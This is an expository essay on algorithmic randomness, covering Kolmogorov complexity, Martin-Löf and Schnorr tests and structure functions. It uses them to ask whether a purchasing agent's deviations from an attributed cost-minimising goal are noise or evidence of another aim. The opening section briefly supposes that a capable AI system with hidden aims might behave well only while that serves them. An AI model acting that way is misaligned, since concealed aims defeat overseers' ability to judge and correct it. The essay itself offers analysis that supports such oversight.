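# Algorithmic randomness and the claim that an AI's deviations from a goal are noise

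## Goal attributions and what they leave unexplained

Algorithmic randomness is the branch of mathematics that studies what it means for an individual sequence of symbols to have no pattern. Ordinary probability theory doesn't distinguish patterned sequences from patternless ones. In a hundred tosses of a fair coin, a hundred heads has the same chance, one in 2¹⁰⁰, as any particular jumble of heads and tails, yet only the hundred heads seem to call for an explanation. Eagle, in *Probability and Randomness*, traces the beginnings of an answer to Laplace: irregular sequences vastly outnumber those that obey some easily grasped rule. In the 1960s Andrei Kolmogorov, Per Martin-Löf and others developed this idea into a theory. The philosopher Thomas Icard summarizes Kolmogorov's version, in which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description, where a description is roughly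 a computer program that prints the object.

The theory bears on the common habit of describing AI systems as pursuing goals, such as a coding agent trying to make the tests pass or a shopping agent looking for the best price. Such descriptions rarely fit everything the system does. People usually call the rest "noise", which may wrongly suggest that it needs no further investigation. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out, good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems grow more capable, because a system with other aims may behave well for as long as that serves them. If a system did have a second aim, the choices that do not fit the first would be an obvious place to look for it.

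### Judging a goal by its predictions

A goal attribution is a description of a system as pursuing a stated goal, used to predict what the system will do. Daniel Dennett defends this practice as the "intentional stance", which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, recommends the stance for AI agents. He concedes the old objection that any goal belongs to the human operator in the case of calculators and compilers, but observes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

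Someone who takes this stance can leave open whether the system wants anything and assess only whether the predictions come true. Matt MacDermott and colleagues built a formal measure on that idea. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) quotes their definition: a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it optimises for the goal predicts it well. The usual example is a mouse in a maze with a piece of cheese. The hypothesis that the mouse is after the cheese predicts its turns if it heads towards the cheese at junction after junction, but predicts nothing if it wanders at random.

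Another approach is to look for the goal inside the system, and Rajcic and Søgaard tried a small version of this. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about large models, since these were toy networks and, as Rajcic and Søgaard admit, a different classifier might have done better. Still, it illustrates their worry that the same goal can be encoded in the weights in very many ways.

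Judging goal attributions by how well they predict behaviour has its own problems. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that in a maze with no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves like a mouse out for a stroll. An attribution therefore has content only where the goal favours some choices over others. They also argue that several attributions can predict the same system well, and that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself. Levine similarly argues that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a picture of the world. These are serious problems for anyone who wants to identify a system's one true goal. They matter less to someone who only wants to predict its behaviour, as long as deviations are understood as deviations from a particular attribution.

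Shopping experiments are a good test of goal attributions because prices make the predictions definite. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) covers 17 language models and over 80,000 trials. When the products on offer had equal ratings, price nearly determined the choice for some models; Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed a bias of 93.2 percentage points towards the cheaper one. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, ran a simpler test with two identical products, one of them 10% more expensive. Llama-3.3-70B never chose the more expensive product, while GPT-4o chose it in 1% of trials, Claude Haiku in 18%, GPT-4o mini in 35% and Amazon's Nova Micro in 44%. Assuming that the model minimises cost therefore predicts Llama-3.3-70B's choices very well, but predicts Nova Micro's little better than chance.

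A smaller model in the same audit, Llama-3.1-8B, chose whichever product came first in about 97% of trials. Buecheler and colleagues put each product first equally often, so a forecaster who believed that this model minimised cost would have been wrong about half the time and might well have concluded that it chose at random. He would have made far fewer errors by predicting that it would choose the first product.

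### A purchasing agent and its 93 exceptions

Suppose a company's purchasing agent makes 1,000 choices, each between two offers for the same item, and someone describes the agent as minimising cost. The agent takes the cheaper offer 907 times, as the description predicts, and the more expensive one 93 times.

The residual is a string of 1,000 bits, one for each choice in order, with a 0 where the agent did what the attribution predicts and a 1 where it did not. Here, 93 of the bits are 1s. Anyone who has the price lists, the attribution and the residual can reconstruct every purchase by working out which offer was cheaper and switching to the other wherever the residual has a 1.

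The purchasing agent's rate of exceptions is realistic. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a page of eight listings that were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from that year, failed to pick the cheaper listing in 9.3% of trials. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4.1 chose among eight listings rather than two and was told to use its judgment on behalf of a typical shopper, not to minimise cost.

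A different goal attribution would yield a different residual from the same purchases. If someone says that the agent minimises cost except when the more expensive offer promises earlier delivery, some 1s may become 0s and vice versa. The same dependence arises in neuroscience. "Noise is a relative concept", according to *Neural variability, or lack thereof*, because it measures how far a system diverges from the function the researcher assumes it has. Researchers who assume that a neuron encodes only a visual stimulus will count all its other activity as noise, including whatever it may contribute to mental imagery. The paper recommends the more cautious phrase "unexplained variability". "Residual" is similarly cautious because it implies nothing about where the exceptions come from.

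### What the attribution saves

One can measure how much a goal attribution explains by how much it shortens the record of choices. Without the attribution, each choice between two offers takes one bit to record, say 0 for the offer listed first and 1 for the offer listed second, so the list of 1,000 choices takes 1,000 bits.

With the attribution, the record has three parts: the goal, the number of exceptions, and which of the 1,000 choices were exceptions. The number of exceptions could be anything from 0 to 1,000, so specifying it takes log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 10. The number of ways to pick 93 exceptions from 1,000 choices, written "1,000 choose 93", has a base-2 logarithm of about 442, so identifying the right set takes about 442 bits. Together, the exceptions take about 442 + 10 = 452 bits. The attribution shortens the record if one can state the goal in fewer than 1,000 − 452 = 548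 bits.

That is a generous allowance. At eight bits a character it leaves room for 68 characters of plain text, and "choose the offer with the lower price" has 37, which makes 296 bits. (How many bits a statement really needs depends on the language in which one writes it, a complication with consequences of its own.) The allowance shrinks as the exceptions multiply:

| Exceptions in 1,000 choices | Bits to say which ones | Bits for their number | Bits left for stating the goal |
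|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 10 | 912 |
| 93 | 442 | 10 | 548 |
| 300 | 876 | 10 | 114 |
| 500 | 995 | 10 | none |

With 500 exceptions, even the briefest statement of the goal adds more to the length of a description than it saves. Llama-3.1-8B, which tends to choose the first product, would have about 500 exceptions if it were described as minimising cost.

A saving of this kind is evidence that the attribution captures a real pattern in the choices, and Dennett used much the same idea as his test for whether a pattern is real. But the attribution may still name the wrong goal. If an agent took the more expensive offer 907 times out of 1,000, its residual would contain 907 1s. Choosing 907 things to include is the same as choosing 93 to leave out, so the exceptions would again take 452 bits to specify. "Minimises cost" would therefore shorten this agent's record just as much, even though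 the agent usually does the opposite. In both cases, the saving shows that the choices are strongly related to price.

The figure of 442 bits for identifying the exceptions also assumes that the recipient of the description knows how many there are but has no idea where they fall. If all 93 came at the end, "the last 93" would identify them in far fewer bits. A less obvious arrangement might also have a shorter description, in which case 442 bits would overstate what the attribution leaves unexplained.

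### Three meanings of "noise"

A defender of the attribution might call the 93 exceptions noise. Wittje (2020), in *Noise*, traces the word from unwanted sound to random fluctuation and to the limits of measurement. Even the short introduction in WSJ's *The Hidden meanings of Noise* (2020) uses it both for fluctuation that is in some way random and for whatever obscures the signal a scientist is looking for. The defender could be making any of three claims about the purchasing agent.

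Calling the exceptions noise could mean that they have no pattern. But the residual, the string of 0s and 1s that marks them, is orderly in one respect, because it has so few 1s. Eagle gives the example of rolling two dice repeatedly and writing 1 for a double six and 0 for anything else. Nearly every entry will be 0, and a gambler who always bets on 0 will nearly always win. The purchasing agent's residual is lopsided in the same way, and the code lengths already account for that, which is how 1,000 bits came down to 452. So the claim has to be that there is no further pattern in where the exceptions fall that would let anyone specify them in appreciably fewer than 442 bits.

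Calling the deviations noise could also mean that chance produced them. This is a claim about how the agent works, that something in the process could have gone either way. Many people would equate it with the claim about pattern. *Chance versus Randomness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives reasons to doubt the assumption that "random" and "by chance" amount to the same thing, which it calls the Commonplace Thesis. A coin lying heads up may have been tossed, or somebody may have placed it that way. The coin looks the same in either case, so only its history can show whether chance was involved.

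The third possible meaning is that the exceptions are irrelevant to the agent's goal. On this reading, the agent aims for low cost, and the exceptions are slips that give no evidence of its aims.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. Chance can produce a pattern, since a fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, though this is very unlikely. Eagle also describes disorder without chance. In some chaotic physical systems, a fixed rule takes each state to exactly one next state, yet a record of only which of two regions the system is in at each step can be as disorderly as a series of coin tosses. The example is disputable because some philosophers, a minority according to Eagle, think that there are chances even in a system whose every step is fixed.

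Chance can also matter a great deal to a system's purpose. *What Is Stochastic Resonance?* describes systems that work better with some random fluctuation than without it. In the textbook case, a detector responds only to signals above a certain strength, and a faint signal is always too weak. When a little random disturbance is added, the signal's peaks sometimes cross the threshold. An engineer who removed the disturbance as irrelevant would stop the detector from picking up the signal.

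Exceptions can follow a pattern and still matter very little. When Allouah and colleagues widened the discount on the cheap listing from 1% to 5%, GPT-4.1's failures fell from 9.3% to 1.3%, so they were concentrated where the discount was small. At the 1% discount, the failures cost less than 0.1% of the price, averaged over all the trials. That makes them irrelevant only if the model was aiming for a low price. When asked to explain such failures, the models sometimes replied that they had preferred the "standard" price, or that the lower one was probably a display error. These explanations deserve little trust, but if one were true, the failures would be what the model's real aim predicts, and dismissing them as slips would assume the goal attribution that they are evidence against.

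Neuroscientists and psychologists draw similar distinctions. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* separates variation that only looks random, because it depends on unexplored factors, from genuine variation, and divides the latter into useful, harmful and neutral. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* warns that whether variation is unwelcome has little to do with whether it is informative. Much of what psychologists have called noise has turned out to be informative. According to Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, the scatter in people's judgments has long-range correlations, so an error now carries information about errors much later on, whereas psychologists often model the scatter as independent errors around the best response.

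That finding concerns people and doesn't settle anything about the purchasing agent, but it shows how easily people can accept a claim about pattern because of the word alone. What would have to be true of the agent's 1,000 bits for the 93 exceptions to have no pattern, and who could establish it? If someone did, would it follow that chance produced the exceptions, or that they are irrelevant to the agent's goal?

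## When a single sequence counts as random

Whether the purchasing agent's 93 exceptions have a pattern is a question about one particular string of bits. The string's probability doesn't answer it, because a fair coin gives every string of the same length the same probability. Yet a fair coin that lands heads forever seems wrong. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, by the law of large numbers, the share of heads should settle at one half, which never happens in an endless run of heads.

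In the 1960s mathematicians found two ways to make this precise. They could look at how short a program can describe the string, or at which statistical tests the string would pass. The two approaches turn out to give almost exactly the same answer.

### The shortest description

*Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968; first published in Russian in 1965) defines the complexity of an object y given another object x as the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. This is usually written K(y|x), or K(y) when the program has no input. Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently had much the same idea, as *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) describes.

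A string of ten thousand 1s has very low complexity because a short loop prints it. Only the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits, depends on the string's length. The binary digits of π look irregular, but a short program computes them too. Any string x can be printed by a program that contains it in full, so K(x) is never much greater than the length of x. The small excess covers the print instruction and some way of marking where the string ends.

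Kolmogorov illustrated K(y|x) with a table of random decimal digits and a second table giving the last digit of each one's square. Given the first table, the second takes very little information to describe, since a short program can do the squaring. Recovering the first table from the second takes more, because every digit except 0 and 5 leaves two candidates. A 9, for example, could have come from a 3 or a 7. The recovery takes 0.8 bits per digit on average, compared with 3.3 bits per digit without the second table.

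No program can compute K(x) for every x. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by no more than a fixed number of bits, whatever x is, but for strings of ten bits that change could easily outweigh the difference between two strings. It is therefore doubtful that there is an objective sense in which 1001011100 is more random than 0101010101, as Finzi and colleagues claim. Kolmogorov thought his measure was meaningful only for large quantities of information, and said it would be meaningless to ask how much information 0110 contains about 1100.

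### How few strings have short descriptions

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves, which can be proved by counting. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits. Programs are also strings of bits, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁹⁸⁹ = 2⁹⁹⁰ − 1 programs shorter than 990 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one in 1,024 of the 1,000-bit strings has a description that saves more than ten bits.

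The usual modern definition of K allows only self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. This restriction leaves fewer programs and so improves the bound slightly, to fewer than one string in 2ᶜ that can be shortened by c bits or more. Fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more, and the fraction that can be shortened by 100 bits or more is smaller than the chance of a fair coin landing heads 100 times in a row.

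Grünwald and Vitányi call a string x of n bits c-random if K(x) is greater than n − c, so a smaller c is a stricter standard. Finzi and colleagues note that n − K(x), the number of bits by which x can be compressed, can also be used to test whether the string came from a fair coin. If a 1,000-bit string has a 980-bit program, either the coin was not fair or it produced a result that a fair coin produces less than once in a million runs.

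The counting argument allows for patterns found by looking at the data, which a statistician would normally distrust. It covers every program of the given length, so the investigator can think of the pattern after seeing the string, provided that he chose the programming language beforehand.

### What a Martin-Löf test is

A string with no short description must also look random to a statistician, though this isn't obvious. About half its bits should be 1s, for instance, and the block 0110 should begin at about one place in sixteen. Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, observed that one can prove such facts one at a time, and asked whether one could prove them all at once. To do that, he had to define a statistical test.

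One simple test uses only the count of 1s in a string of 1,000 bits. At the level 1/2, it rejects strings whose count differs from 500 by more than 11. The threshold rises to 18 at the level 1/4 and to 52 at the level 1/1,024. With these thresholds, the test rejects no more than the stated share of all strings. The rejected sets are also nested, since a count more than 52 away from 500 is also more than 18 away. The purchasing agent's residual has a count of 93 and fails even at the level 2⁻⁵⁵⁶, so it doesn't look like the result of fair coin flips.

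A Martin-Löf test is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃, …, each inside the one before, where Uₘ contains at most one in 2ᵐ of the strings of any given length. There must also be a program that lists the members of every set, though it may list them in any order and run forever. A string in Uₘ will eventually be listed, but there may be no way to know whether a string that hasn't been listed yet ever will be. Martin-Löf called the need for such a program the weakest requirement imaginable, and added that the tests statisticians use are much simpler.

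For infinite sequences, each set Uₘ contains finite strings that a sequence could begin with. If a string is in Uₘ, so is every string that continues it. An infinite sequence fails the test if, for every m, some beginning of it is in Uₘ. An infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if it fails no test.

Without the condition about listing, no sequence would be random. Take any infinite sequence y, and let Uₘ contain the first m bits of y together with all their continuations. A sequence of fair coin flips begins with those m bits with probability 2⁻ᵐ, so the sets shrink as fast as a test requires. Each set also contains a beginning of y, so y fails the test they form.

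The logician Alonzo Church had found the same problem in an earlier definition by Richard von Mises, which required the share of 1s to stay the same in any subsequence that a rule could pick out. If any function counts as a rule, one rule picks out exactly the places where the 1s are, so no sequence can satisfy the definition unless the probability of a 1 is 0 or 1.

The listing condition removes the tests that cause this trouble. A program that lists the first m bits of y for every m computes y, and most sequences have no such program. The digits of π do have one, so they correctly fail. There are also only as many tests as programs, so one can number the tests 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each test rejects a set of infinite sequences with probability zero, and a numbered series of such sets together still has probability zero. Nearly every infinite sequence therefore passes all the tests.

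### One test that covers the rest

Martin-Löf also showed that a single test can replace all the others. He went through every program that lists levels and strings, and cut each list off just before any entry that would break the rules for a test. This gave him a numbered list of all the tests. He combined them by putting into Uₘ whatever test 1 rejects at level m + 1, whatever test 2 rejects at level m + 2, and so on. The shares add up to at most 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ + 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺²⁾ + …, which is 2⁻ᵐ, so the combination is also a test.

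This is the universal test. If test number 5 rejects a string at the level 2⁻³⁰, the universal test rejects it at 2⁻²⁵ or stricter. The universal test detects any regularity that another test detects, though its rejection level may be weaker by at most a factor that depends only on the other test's number.

If a finite string can be shortened by at most k bits, the strictest level at which the universal test rejects it is 2⁻ᵏ, up to a constant factor. (Martin-Löf measured a string's complexity given its length.) The proof explains why patterns and short descriptions go together. One direction of the proof shows that compressibility is itself a test. Fewer than one in 2ᵐ strings of a given length can be shortened by more than m bits, and a program can list them by running all the shorter programs in parallel and recording their outputs.

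Conversely, suppose some test puts a 1,000-bit string in U₂₀. The test's list has at most 2⁹⁸⁰ strings of that length at that level, so 980 bits are enough to give the string's place on the list. Anyone who has the test can run its program until it reaches that place and read off the string. So a string with any statistical oddity shared by no more than one string in a million can be compressed by about 20 bits, minus the few bits it takes to state the test.

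### Infinite sequences and finite ones

Under Kolmogorov's original measure, every infinite sequence has beginnings with descriptions much shorter than themselves, which rules out the natural definition of a random sequence as one with no such beginnings. Suppose a sequence starts with 1011, which is binary for 11. Its first 15 bits are 1011 and the 11 bits after it. A program can reconstruct all 15 from the last 11 by counting them and writing the count in binary in front. This saves four bits, apart from the fixed length of the program. A starting block of 20 bits would save 20 bits in the same way, and the method works, with small adjustments, for every sequence.

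In his 1972 paper *The Process Complexity and Effective Random Tests*, Claus-Peter Schnorr solved the problem by allowing only programs that work in one direction, so that adding bits to the end of a program can extend its output but never change what it has already printed. That rules out the counting trick, where a single extra bit changes the count and hence the start of the output. Schnorr justified the restriction by arguing that people also look for regularities from the beginning onwards, and that nobody who wants to understand a book reads it backwards.

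With this change, he could prove that an infinite sequence is Martin-Löf random if and only if, for some fixed number c, no beginning of the sequence can be shortened by more than c bits. Leonid Levin proved a version independently, and mathematicians call the result the Levin–Schnorr theorem. It also holds for self-delimiting programs, the kind that Chaitin used, where the condition is that K of the first n bits is at least n − c for every n.

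An infinite sequence is either random or not, because the savings either stay below some fixed limit or don't, and the answer is the same for every universal test and programming language. Finite strings can't be classified this way. A thousand 0s followed by a Martin-Löf random sequence is itself a Martin-Löf random sequence, since the 0s add only a fixed amount to the savings. So no finite beginning, however regular, can rule out randomness in the infinite sense, and none can guarantee it. An agent has made only finitely many choices, so its residual is always finite. One can ask how many bits of pattern the residual contains, but not whether it is random in the yes-or-no sense.

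### When exceptions are rarer than heads

The purchasing agent's residual is far from random by the standard of a fair coin, simply because 1s are rare in it. But nobody who calls the exceptions noise means that the agent deviates half the time. A biased coin that lands heads in 9.3% of tosses would also produce compressible strings, and its results would still be a matter of chance. Grünwald and Vitányi give the general rule that n tosses of a coin with bias p have a complexity close to n × H(p), where H(p) is the coin's entropy. The entropy is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin and about 0.446 for this one.

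Martin-Löf extended his definition to cover such cases. For any probability distribution P that a program can compute, a test for P works as before, except that it measures the size of each set by its probability under P instead of by counting strings. Universal tests exist for these distributions too. A string can be typical of one distribution and very atypical of another.

The randomness deficiency of a string x says how atypical it is, in bits:

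deficiency of x under P = −log₂ P(x) − K(x|P)

The first term is the length of x in bits under a code designed for P, which gives shorter codewords to more probable strings. The second is the length of the shortest description of x for someone who already knows P. If the deficiency is near zero, P's code describes x about as briefly as possible, and x has no regularities beyond those that P implies. A large deficiency means that x has some further pattern.

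Suppose that under P the purchasing agent's choices are independent, and each has a 9.3% chance of being an exception. A particular string x with 93 exceptions and 907 other choices then has probability 0.093⁹³ × 0.907⁹⁰⁷. Each exception adds about 3.43 bits to −log₂ P(x), and each other choice adds about 0.14, for a total of about 446 bits. The deficiency of the residual is therefore about 446 − K(x|P).

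This figure falls between the 442 bits needed to identify the exceptions when their number is known and the 452 bits needed when it is not. Someone who knows only the rate of 9.3% can expect about 93 exceptions, so specifying the exact number takes about 4 bits rather than 10.

Every string with 93 exceptions has the same code length under P, 446 bits, wherever the exceptions fall, so the deficiencies of these strings differ only because of K(x|P). If the exceptions were the last 93 choices, a program of a few dozen bits could describe the residual, and the deficiency would be around 400. If they all fell within the first 500 choices, with no other pattern, identifying them would take about 342 bits plus a short instruction, so the deficiency would be roughly 100. If they were scattered with no pattern at all, the deficiency would be close to zero.

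The counting argument also applies to these cases. A string with a deficiency of at least c has a probability of at most 2⁻ᶜ × 2^(−K(x|P)), and with self-delimiting programs, the numbers 2^(−K(x|P)) sum to at most 1 over all strings. The strings with a deficiency of at least c therefore have a total probability of at most 2⁻ᶜ. If the agent's exceptions were independent and had a 9.3% chance each, a deficiency of 100 bits would practically never occur.

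In practice nobody knows the true rate, and 9.3% is only the share of exceptions the agent happened to produce. Martin-Löf was also uneasy about assuming a rate, because the bias of a physical coin need not be a number that any program can compute. He proposed a definition that needs no rate, in which a string is compared only with others that have the same number of 1s. The test is whether the 1s are placed at random among the available positions. The purchasing agent's string x passes if K(x), given the numbers of 0s and 1s, is close to log₂ of "1,000 choose 93", or 442 bits.

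Under this definition, a string in which 1s are rare enough can't begin with a 1 and still count as random. If an agent's only deviation in 1,000 purchases is on the first, the phrase "only the first" describes its residual, whereas a typical position would take about 10 bits to specify. A single random deviation would land on the first purchase one time in a thousand, so this isn't strong evidence of a pattern, but it would justify checking what was special about that purchase. If the agent had deviated 93 times, a deviation on the first purchase would mean almost nothing.

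A residual is therefore random only relative to a distribution. An endless run of 1s is typical of a coin that always lands heads. Every finite string has a deficiency of about zero under the distribution that gives it probability 1, because both terms in the definition are then close to zero. Terwijn argues that there is no absolute notion of randomness, and that one always has to specify what an object is random with respect to. So someone who says that the agent's exceptions are patternless has to say what chance process they are supposed to resemble. "Independent deviations at a fixed rate" is the natural answer, but it is a substantive assumption, and a different one would have different consequences.

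### Schnorr's objection

Martin-Löf's definition has been the standard one for decades, but some mathematicians think it counts too many things as tests. Schnorr objected in *A Unified Approach to the Definition of Random Sequences* (1971) that a real test must let us see when a sequence fails it, and that Martin-Löf's tests do not always do so.

Part of the problem is that we may be unable to compute the probability of the set Uₘ. We know that it is at most 2⁻ᵐ, but while the program is listing the set's members, we may not know how much of that probability is still to come. If we could compute the total, we could wait until the members not yet listed had a combined probability below, say, one in a billion.

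Schnorr put the objection in terms of a gambler who bets on the bits of a sequence one after another at fair odds. The sequence passes every Martin-Löf test exactly when no strategy in a certain class makes the gambler's capital grow without limit. For strategies in this class, a program need only be able to approximate the capital from below. It can confirm that the gambler has at least a hundred coins, but it may never be able to confirm that he has no more than that. Schnorr saw no reason for this asymmetry. He also showed that requiring approximation from above instead gives a different class of random sequences.

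Schnorr thought that the definition should include only those properties of randomness that have "a physical meaning", by which he meant those that statistical experience could establish. He concluded that we should call a sequence random even if a gambler's winnings on it grow without limit, provided they grow so slowly that no effective method could detect the growth, because the sequence then behaves exactly like a random one.

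Schnorr's own definition therefore allows fewer tests. A Schnorr test, as *Subcomputable Schnorr Randomness* (2016) defines it, is a Martin-Löf test for which a program can compute the probability of every Uₘ. In the betting version, a program must be able to compute the gambler's capital, and the capital must repeatedly exceed some computable bound that grows without limit. Because there are fewer tests to pass, every Martin-Löf random sequence is also Schnorr random, but some Schnorr random sequences fail a Martin-Löf test. *An effectivization of the law of large numbers for algorithmically random sequences* (2022) sets out both definitions for biased coins too, so the disagreement isn't limited to fair coins.

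The usual reply is that Martin-Löf's definition is robust. Franklin and Porter (2020) explain in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* that he started from the idea that random sequences are statistically typical, and that others later reached the same class of sequences from incompressibility and from unpredictability. This agreement makes it plausible that the class is the right one, a claim some researchers call the Martin-Löf–Chaitin thesis. *Randomness* (2015) compares it to the Church–Turing thesis about what computers can do, which is also not the kind of statement that anyone could prove or refute.

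We don't find this reply conclusive, and Schnorr had anticipated it.

Martin-Löf's class of random sequences is robust, since several approaches lead to it, including a repaired version of von Mises's definition and a notion of "probability zero" from constructive mathematics. Franklin and Porter add that small technical changes to Martin-Löf's definition often produce a different class, which is why the field now has so many definitions of randomness.

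A better argument for Martin-Löf's definition is that it has a universal test, while Schnorr's, as he conceded, has none. For any one of Schnorr's tests, one can construct a computable sequence that passes it, so no single test rejects every sequence that the others reject. Schnorr regarded the lack of a universal test as an advantage because it allows for degrees of randomness among computable sequences.

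According to *Predictability and Randomness* (2024), Müller made the opposite objection in 1972, arguing that Martin-Löf allowed too few tests. A program can approximate some Martin-Löf random sequences by guessing each bit and revising the guess until it is correct, and Müller considered it a defect to call such sequences random.

The choice between these definitions doesn't matter for the purchasing agent's 1,000 bits, because they disagree only about infinite sequences. But Schnorr's requirement that a failure be observable makes sense for finite residuals too. An investigator can meet it by choosing an ordinary compression program before looking at the data. If the exceptions were independent and occurred at a rate of 9.3%, he would expect a compressed length of 446 bits. If the program shortens the residual to 426 bits, 20 fewer than expected, the odds against independent exceptions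 are about a million to one. If the program doesn't shorten it, the residual has passed one test.

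## Splitting a record into pattern and noise

If a compression program makes an agent's residual much shorter than expected, the goal attribution has missed a pattern. The natural fix is to add that pattern, which leaves fewer deviations to explain. But an attribution with enough clauses could cover every purchase the agent ever made, leaving nothing to call noise. Separating pattern from noise therefore requires a rule for when to stop adding clauses.

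According to *Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, Kolmogorov proposed such a rule at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. His only written account of it is an abstract of a few lines from 1974, which Vereshchagin and Vitányi reproduce and develop into a theory in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*. The idea is to describe the data in two parts, a model followed by the extra information needed to pick out the actual data, and to count the bits in both.

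### An agent that pays more for urgent orders

Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent, like the company's, makes 1,000 choices between two offers and takes the more expensive one 93 times. The hospital marked 73 of the orders as urgent, and the agent took the more expensive offer on all of them. The other 20 expensive purchases are scattered among the ordinary orders with no pattern. The sender and recipient of the description both have the hospital's order book, which gives the prices and shows which orders were urgent.

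Describing this agent as minimising cost leaves 93 deviations, marked by 1s in the residual, and identifying them takes about 442 bits, the same as for the company's agent. Adding an exception for urgent orders leaves only 20 deviations, which take about 138 bits to identify.

Stating the plain goal again takes 296 bits, and adding the clause " unless urgent" takes another 112. Stating the number of deviations takes 10 bits in either case. The complete description is 296 + 10 + 442 = 748 bits long without the clause and 408 + 10 + 138 = 556 bits long with it. The clause adds 112 bits to the statement of the goal and removes 304 from the rest of the description. These figures are only illustrative, but a more compact encoding of English would shorten the clause further.

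The 73 urgent purchases counted as noise only while the attribution left out urgency. Adding the clause about urgency to the description of the agent did not change the agent itself.

The same clause would make the description of the company's agent worse. Suppose 73 of the company's orders were also urgent, and its agent paid more on 7 of them, about its usual rate. "Lower price unless urgent" would explain those 7 purchases but wrongly predict the other 66, so the number of deviations would rise from 93 to 152. Identifying them would take about 610 bits, and the whole description would be 1,028 bits long, which is longer than a list of the 1,000 choices.

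### Models as sets of possible records

In Kolmogorov's proposal, a model is a finite set S of strings that includes the data x. For the claim that the hospital's agent chooses the lower price with 93 exceptions, S is the set of all records that differ from the lower-price choices in exactly 93 places, and x is the actual record.

A two-part description of x begins with a program that lists the members of S, whose shortest version has K(S) bits. It then gives the position of x in the list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. Since a two-part description is one way of describing x, it can't be shorter than the shortest description, apart from a constant:

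K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S| + a constant

The second part counts as noise if x is a typical member of S, meaning that K(x|S) is close to log₂|S|. In that case, no description of x given S is much shorter than its position in a list of the set's members. When every member of S is equally probable, the randomness deficiency of x is log₂|S| − K(x|S).

The hospital's record is far from typical of the set with 93 exceptions. Someone who has that set can identify the record by specifying the clause about urgency (112 bits), the new number of deviations (10 bits) and which choices deviated (138 bits). This takes 260 bits instead of 442, so the record has a deficiency of at least about 182 bits. Fewer than one in 2¹⁸⁰ of the set's members are that atypical. In the smaller set, where the agent follows "lower price unless urgent" with 20 exceptions, the record's deficiency is close to zero.

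Vereshchagin and Vitányi explain typicality with a picture of rain. A sender with little bandwidth can transmit only that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random. The new picture will do as well as the original if the original was a typical picture of rain. A simulation of the hospital's agent that paid more on 93 randomly chosen orders would fail this standard, because anyone with the order book would soon notice that it neglected urgent orders. A simulation that followed the longer attribution and deviated on 20 random orders would pass.

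A good model of a record must be simple, as well as being a set of which the record is typical. Typicality isn't enough, as Vitányi points out in *Meaningful Information*, because every record is typical of the set that contains only that record. A program that lists that set must contain the whole record.

A two-part description is a model of the record, and it doesn't have to identify what actually produced the record. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all land tails. A method that answered "a fair coin" would be right about the cause, but they call it a bad method because the record is nothing like a typical result of fair tosses. A two-part description therefore doesn't establish whether chance produced the deviations.

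### The structure function

To find the best model, Kolmogorov considered what happens as the limit on its complexity rises. His structure function gives the size of the smallest suitable set for each limit α:

h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

With a limit near zero, the best available model of 1,000 choices may be "any 1,000 choices", which leaves all 1,000 bits to specify. A higher limit allows more detailed models with fewer members. For the hospital's agent, the models discussed so far give these points:

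| Model | Bits for the model | Bits to pick out the record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1,000 choices | a few | 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Lower price, 93 exceptions | 306 | 442 | 748 |
| Lower price unless urgent, 20 exceptions | 418 | 138 | 556 |
| This exact record | 556 | 0 | 556 |

Assume that no model describes the record in fewer total bits, so that the record's complexity K(x) is 556 bits. The curve can never fall below the line h(α) = 556 − α, because the total α + h(α) would then be less than K(x). Vereshchagin and Vitányi call this the sufficiency line.

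To the left of 418 bits, the curve is above the line. The models allowed there are too simple, so some of the pattern is counted as noise, which is called underfitting. The gap between the curve and the line measures how much of the pattern is miscounted. At 306 bits the gap is 748 − 556 = 192 bits, close to the 182 bits of deficiency found by other means.

To the right of 418 bits, the curve runs along the line, and the models overfit. Each bit added to the model to name some of the 20 leftover orders removes at most one bit from the rest of the description. In the last row of the table, the model contains every accident of the record. A search for the best-fitting model, with no limit on complexity, will always end there.

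A sufficient statistic is a set whose two-part description is as short as K(x), apart from a constant. The term comes from ordinary statistics, where it means a summary of the data that keeps everything relevant to the question. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic for the bias of a coin because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. In Kolmogorov's theory, a record can have many sufficient statistics, since every set on the line is one. The simplest is the minimal sufficient statistic. For the hospital's agent it is "lower price unless urgent, 20 exceptions", which divides the record into 418 bits of pattern and 138 bits of noise.

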